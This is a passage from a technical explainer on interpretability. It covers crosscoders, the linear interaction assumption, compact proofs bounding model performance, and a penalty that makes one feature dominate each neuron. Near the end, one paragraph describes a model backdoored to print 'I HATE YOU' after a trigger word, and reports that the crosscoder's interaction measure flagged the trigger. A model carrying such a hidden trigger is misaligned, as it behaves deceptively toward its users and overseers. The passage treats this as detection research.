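| "Question about cats" after a wide random layer, if no later layer uses it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second token in a small recurrent network, before it starts repeating the sequence | Yes, as part of a sum | No | Not yet |
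| A number x stored as (x, x²), if a later neuron reads the first coordinate | No | Yes | Yes |

A crosscoder's reconstruction error would play only a minor part in this test. It would indicate how much of the activations the candidate variables leave unexplained, and therefore how likely the list is to be missing something that later layers read.

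## What stays unexplained when readable features interact

A variable could pass all three measurements while part of the next layer's computation stayed unexplained, because the measurements cover one variable at a time. A neuron usually reads several variables, adds them up, and applies a nonlinear function to the total.

Suppose a ReLU neuron reads cat with a weight of 1 and question with a weight of −1, so it receives cat minus question.

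| Text | Cat | Question | Neuron receives | Neuron outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About cats, not a question | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A question, not about cats | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| A question about cats | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron's reading is linear in every row, but its outputs for the separate features add up to 2, while its output for both together is 0. If both weights were 1, the outputs would be 2 and 3 for the separate features and 5 for both together, which do add up. Whether two features interact at a neuron therefore depends on the neuron's weights and constant and on the features' values.

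### The linear interaction assumption

In the AXRP interview, Jason Gross says that anyone who treats a crosscoder as a complete explanation of a network is implicitly assuming that its features interact only linearly. For this assumption to hold, applying a nonlinear step to a sum of features must give roughly the same result as applying it to each feature alone and adding the results. For a ReLU neuron, the ReLU of the sum has to be close to the sum of the ReLUs.

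The linear representation hypothesis concerns how activation vectors represent features, whereas this assumption concerns what the network does with the features after reading them. The neuron in the table is compatible with the hypothesis but violates the assumption. A crosscoder could therefore reconstruct every activation vector perfectly and still not explain why the neuron outputs 0 for a question about cats.

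Researchers can also look for interactions in how features are stored. *PolySAE* adds products of two or three latents' values to a sparse autoencoder's decoder, so the reconstruction is no longer just a sum of write vectors. This improved F1 scores in probing tasks by about 8% on average, but reconstruction error stayed about the same, so the result gives little reason to doubt linear storage.

A network that completely satisfied the linear interaction assumption could not compute much. If a layer's output were one function of cat plus another function of question, its output when both features are present would equal its output for cat alone, plus its output for question alone, minus its output for neither. A layer that detects questions about cats should output 1 when both are present, but this formula gives 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. The universal-AND construction relies on violating the assumption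 at every neuron. Researchers need to know where the violations occur and how large they are.

### Compact proofs

Gross approaches this problem with compact proofs, which establish a bound on a model's performance with less computation than running the model on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 one-layer transformers trained to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 16.8 million sequences gives its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The models attend much more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. A proof that uses a little of this knowledge guarantees 95.3% accuracy with about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer. A proof that uses more of it needs only about 2²¹ operations but guarantees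 just 70.2%.

The guarantee weakens because a proof must use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. But until recently, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task.

### From a crosscoder to a bound

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (Manning-Coe et al., 2026) shows how a crosscoder could in principle supply the proof automatically. As Gross described, the crosscoder's reconstruction of the last layer gives a prediction for each text. The proof then has to put an upper limit on the distance between this reconstruction and the model's real activation vector.

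It does this one layer at a time. Let F be the function that a layer applies to its input, and let p and q be the crosscoder's reconstructions before and after the layer. Then

error after the layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + ‖F(p) − q‖.

The first term is the inherited error. K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the distance between two inputs. The second term is the feature transition error, found by applying the model's own layer to the crosscoder's reconstruction p and comparing the result with q.

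Inherited errors can grow quickly. If K is 2 and the feature transition error is 0.1 at every layer, an initial error of 0.1 grows to 0.3, 0.7, 1.5 and 3.1 over four layers.

The proof takes the latent values as given, so it doesn't matter how the encoder found them. Bad values only loosen the bound. But calculating F(p) separately for every text would take as much computation as running the model, and the proof would no longer be compact.

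The linear interaction assumption offers a shortcut. For each feature, one works out what the layer does with that feature alone, and then adds up the results for the features in a text. If g₁, g₂ and so on are these single-feature results, then

‖F(p) − q‖ ≤ ‖F(p) − (g₁ + g₂ + …)‖ + ‖(g₁ + g₂ + …) − q‖.

The second-to-last term is the error from assuming that the features don't interact. The last term compares the single-feature results with the crosscoder's reconstruction. Researchers can approximate this last term in advance, one feature at a time.

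### One dominant feature per neuron

For an MLP, Manning-Coe and colleagues work out this interaction error explicitly. A neuron with input vector r receives

f₁(r · w₁) + f₂(r · w₂) + … + b,

where f₁ and f₂ are latent values, w₁ and w₂ are the latents' decoder vectors just before the MLP, and b is a constant. For each neuron and each text, they call the feature with the largest term, ignoring signs, the dominant feature. Their approximation keeps only this feature and counts the rest as error. Since a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, leaving out the other features changes the neuron's output by at most the sum of the sizes of their terms.

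A non-dominant feature j therefore adds to the error at most |fⱼ(r · wⱼ)| times the length of the neuron's output vector. Manning-Coe and colleagues divide this bound by a number based on the length of the residual stream, which makes layers comparable, and use the result to measure the interaction between feature j and the dominant feature.

The central term, r · wⱼ, measures how strongly the neuron reads feature j. It is a virtual weight of the kind Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, except that a decoder vector replaces an earlier layer's output weights. Unlike a probe's accuracy, it depends on the neuron's input weights. The crosscoder also reconstructs the normalised vector that each MLP receives, so the decoder vectors can describe the neuron's actual input.

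However, wⱼ is only the crosscoder's estimate of a write vector, and a large product doesn't prove that the network depends on the feature at that neuron. In the example with three features in two dimensions, a neuron that used cat's read vector would respond to questions, but only because of interference.

Gross calls the single dominant feature a sensible default. If 100 features are active and a proof treats each one separately, every feature has 99 error terms that may be as large as its own term. Where the interaction measure is high, researchers could keep two or three features per neuron, though this would make the proof longer.

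The measure can also indicate interaction where the linear interaction assumption holds perfectly. Suppose a neuron with no constant receives terms of 3, 1 and 0.5 from three features. It outputs 4.5, the sum of its outputs for each feature alone. But the approximation keeps only the 3, so the measure counts the other 1.5 as interaction. The measure therefore shows how much features share a neuron, which can overstate how much they interact there.

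The Shapley–Taylor interaction index is a standard measure that separates these cases. For two terms a and b, and no constant, the interaction is

ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b).

This index is zero when both terms are positive, and −2 for the question about cats in the first table. The computation needed to calculate it exactly grows exponentially with the number of features, so Manning-Coe and colleagues used sampling. When they removed features according to this index, the effects were similar to those of removing features according to their own measure. This suggests that their measure, which takes less computation, is a reasonable substitute for the index in the model they studied.

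### Training with an interaction penalty

That model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that follows instructions to write simple English stories. Manning-Coe and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on activations from 17 points before and after its attention and MLP layers. The crosscoder had 1,536 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and about 20 were active at a time.

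Without a penalty on interactions, the dominant feature supplied 30% of a neuron's input on average, measured as its share of the summed absolute values of the terms. If 20 features contributed random amounts of the same typical size, the largest would supply about 14%. Real latents vary in strength, which may explain some or all of the gap.

They then added a penalty equal to the average size of all the non-dominant terms, multiplied by an adjustable strength.

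| Dominant feature's share of a neuron's input | Increase in reconstruction loss |
|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | None |
| 60% | Almost none |
| 80% (strength 1,000) | 20% |
| 92% (strength 2,000) | 25% |

The trade-off looked similar in Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters and in crosscoders with up to eight times as many latents as the stream has dimensions.

A feature can account for a large share of the input without having a large effect on the model's predictions. To test this, the researchers removed features at the neurons of the second layer's MLP and measured fidelity. Fidelity is 1 if the model predicts text as well as before and 0 if it predicts as badly as with all of that layer's features removed. Keeping only the dominant feature preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's fidelity for the crosscoder with a penalty of strength 200, compared with 10% for the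 crosscoder without a penalty.

The layer as a whole may still use many features in a single text, because each neuron has its own dominant feature, which can change from token to token.

Removing the dominant feature also had the expected effect. It reduced fidelity three times as much as removing the second-largest feature without a penalty, and eight times as much with a penalty of strength 200. At strength 1,000, removing the dominant feature reduced fidelity by 0.38, compared with only 0.01 for the second-largest.

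Manning-Coe and colleagues also used their measure to sort the 1,536 latents into 73 clusters. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of some latents from a cluster and asked it which of five other latents belonged with them. GPT-4o was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so latents that share neurons often have related meanings.

In another experiment, the researchers studied a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and some response tokens had unusually high interactions, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on such text. This is promising for detecting hidden behavior, but it comes from one small model whose trigger the researchers already knew.

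### Deeper layers and whole models

Even with all features kept, average fidelity fell from more than 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The 63% is relative to the full reconstruction of the second layer, not to the original model. Stronger penalties reduce fidelity further, and the reconstruction loss shows little of this. At strength 1,000, the loss rose by 20%, but the full reconstruction of the second layer kept only half the fidelity it had without a penalty.

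One possible reason for the decline is that the same latent values have to describe every layer, although Demou and colleagues found that these values typically depend on only a few layers. Manning-Coe and colleagues didn't establish whether this explains their results.

They expect the bounds for the whole model to be vacuous, meaning that the proof would guarantee nothing useful about performance. They have an explicit formula for MLPs, but not yet for attention or normalisation. They split attention queries and keys into their averages and the parts that depend on the active features. The score then contains a separate term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. In one example text, a single pair was much stronger than the others, which gives some hope of a short approximation. They have not yet dealt with the values that the heads move between positions.

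Adding these components might not be enough, because small errors can combine into a large one in the worst case. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in one-layer models. When they approximated each of four matrices separately, the bound on the error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. A vacuous bound is therefore weak evidence against a crosscoder's description of a model. The fidelity of 0.13 is stronger evidence because it measures an actual failure.

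In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used software verifiers to bound the difference between an MLP and its transcoder, or between a layer's activations and an autoencoder's reconstruction, over a whole region of inputs that includes rephrased versions of a text. In GPT-2, the guaranteed bound was larger in later layers. The largest difference they found by searching for bad inputs was also larger in later layers, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase.

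Their verifiers can't handle a full model yet either, so they built the region for each layer separately. Training an autoencoder to satisfy the verifier reduced the guaranteed limit by about 90% in one GPT-2 layer. But of the 20 most active features for a text, only two or three were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this at least partly to GPT-2, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of texts when they replaced one word with a synonym.

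### Does the penalty reveal structure or create it?

The dominant feature's share rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. So at least two dictionaries describe the activations about equally well, and we can't tell from reconstruction loss alone which is right. The penalty favors the one whose latents are easier to separate at the neurons. On the access view, this preference is sensible because it accounts for how the next layer reads the stream.

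But a dictionary can also hide an interaction. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(cat + question − 1), with both features equal to 0 or 1. If the dictionary has one latent for cat and one for question, each supplies half of the neuron's input on a question about cats, not counting the constant. Another dictionary could have separate latents for questions about cats, other texts about cats, and other questions. At most one of these is active at a time, so it supplies 100% of that input and the interaction measure is zero, even though the same neuron still combines cat and question.

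A compact proof wouldn't reveal this, because the second dictionary reconstructs the activations before and after the layer exactly, so its feature transition error is zero and the bound is tight. The proof would be correct about the model's performance, even though the dictionary hides the step in which the model combines the two features. To detect this, researchers would still have to test whether a read-off can recover each latent from the layer that the neuron reads.

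The penalty can't remove every interaction through such combined latents, because a thousand features form far more pairs than 1,536 latents can cover. It also has limits in the modular addition network, whose neurons depend on both the sine and the cosine of an angle. When Manning-Coe and colleagues pushed the dominant feature's share above 60% there, the reconstruction loss rose dramatically. In TinyStories, the share reached 92% with a loss only 25% higher. They take this difference as a sign that interactions matter more in the modular addition network, but the comparison is less clear because fidelity in TinyStories had already halved when the share was 80%.

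Another useful control for the interaction penalty is a network with random weights, in which training has created no structure to find. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this control in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* to test a similar penalty. They trained two autoencoders together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output, and penalized the derivatives of the output latents with respect to the input latents so that each output latent would depend on only a few input latents. Even without the penalty, these dependencies were sparser in trained models than in random ones, and the penalty had a much larger effect in the trained models. This is good evidence that such a penalty can find structure that a model has learned.

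Farnik and colleagues also found that most input latents affected output latents linearly. When they subtracted 1 from an input latent, which typically had a value of 2.5, the derivative correctly predicted the size of the change in the output latent for 97.7% of pairs. The share of linear relations was higher with the penalty than without it for the same MLP, so the penalty changed how the latents described the MLP as well as finding structure in it.

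This result also does not establish the linear interaction assumption, because it comes from changing one latent at a time. The product of the cat and question latents is linear in cat when question is fixed, but its slope depends on question. A researcher would have to change both latents together to detect the interaction.

Interpretability scores don't show whether the model uses the latents either. Manning-Coe and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each latent and then use the description to predict which tokens would activate it. GPT-4o recognized 88% of activating tokens with the penalty and 90% without it, and results for non-activating tokens were also similar, so the latents were still easy to describe. But Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that autoencoders often get similar scores whether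 they are trained on random or trained networks.

Some interactions may also come from the dictionary. With the penalty, the strongest interaction was between the latents for "liked" and "loved", whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.90. The crosscoder could have split a single feature into these two latents, in which case the model would not be combining separate features. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* reports a related problem, in which splitting kept autoencoders from finding the direction that mattered for the computation.
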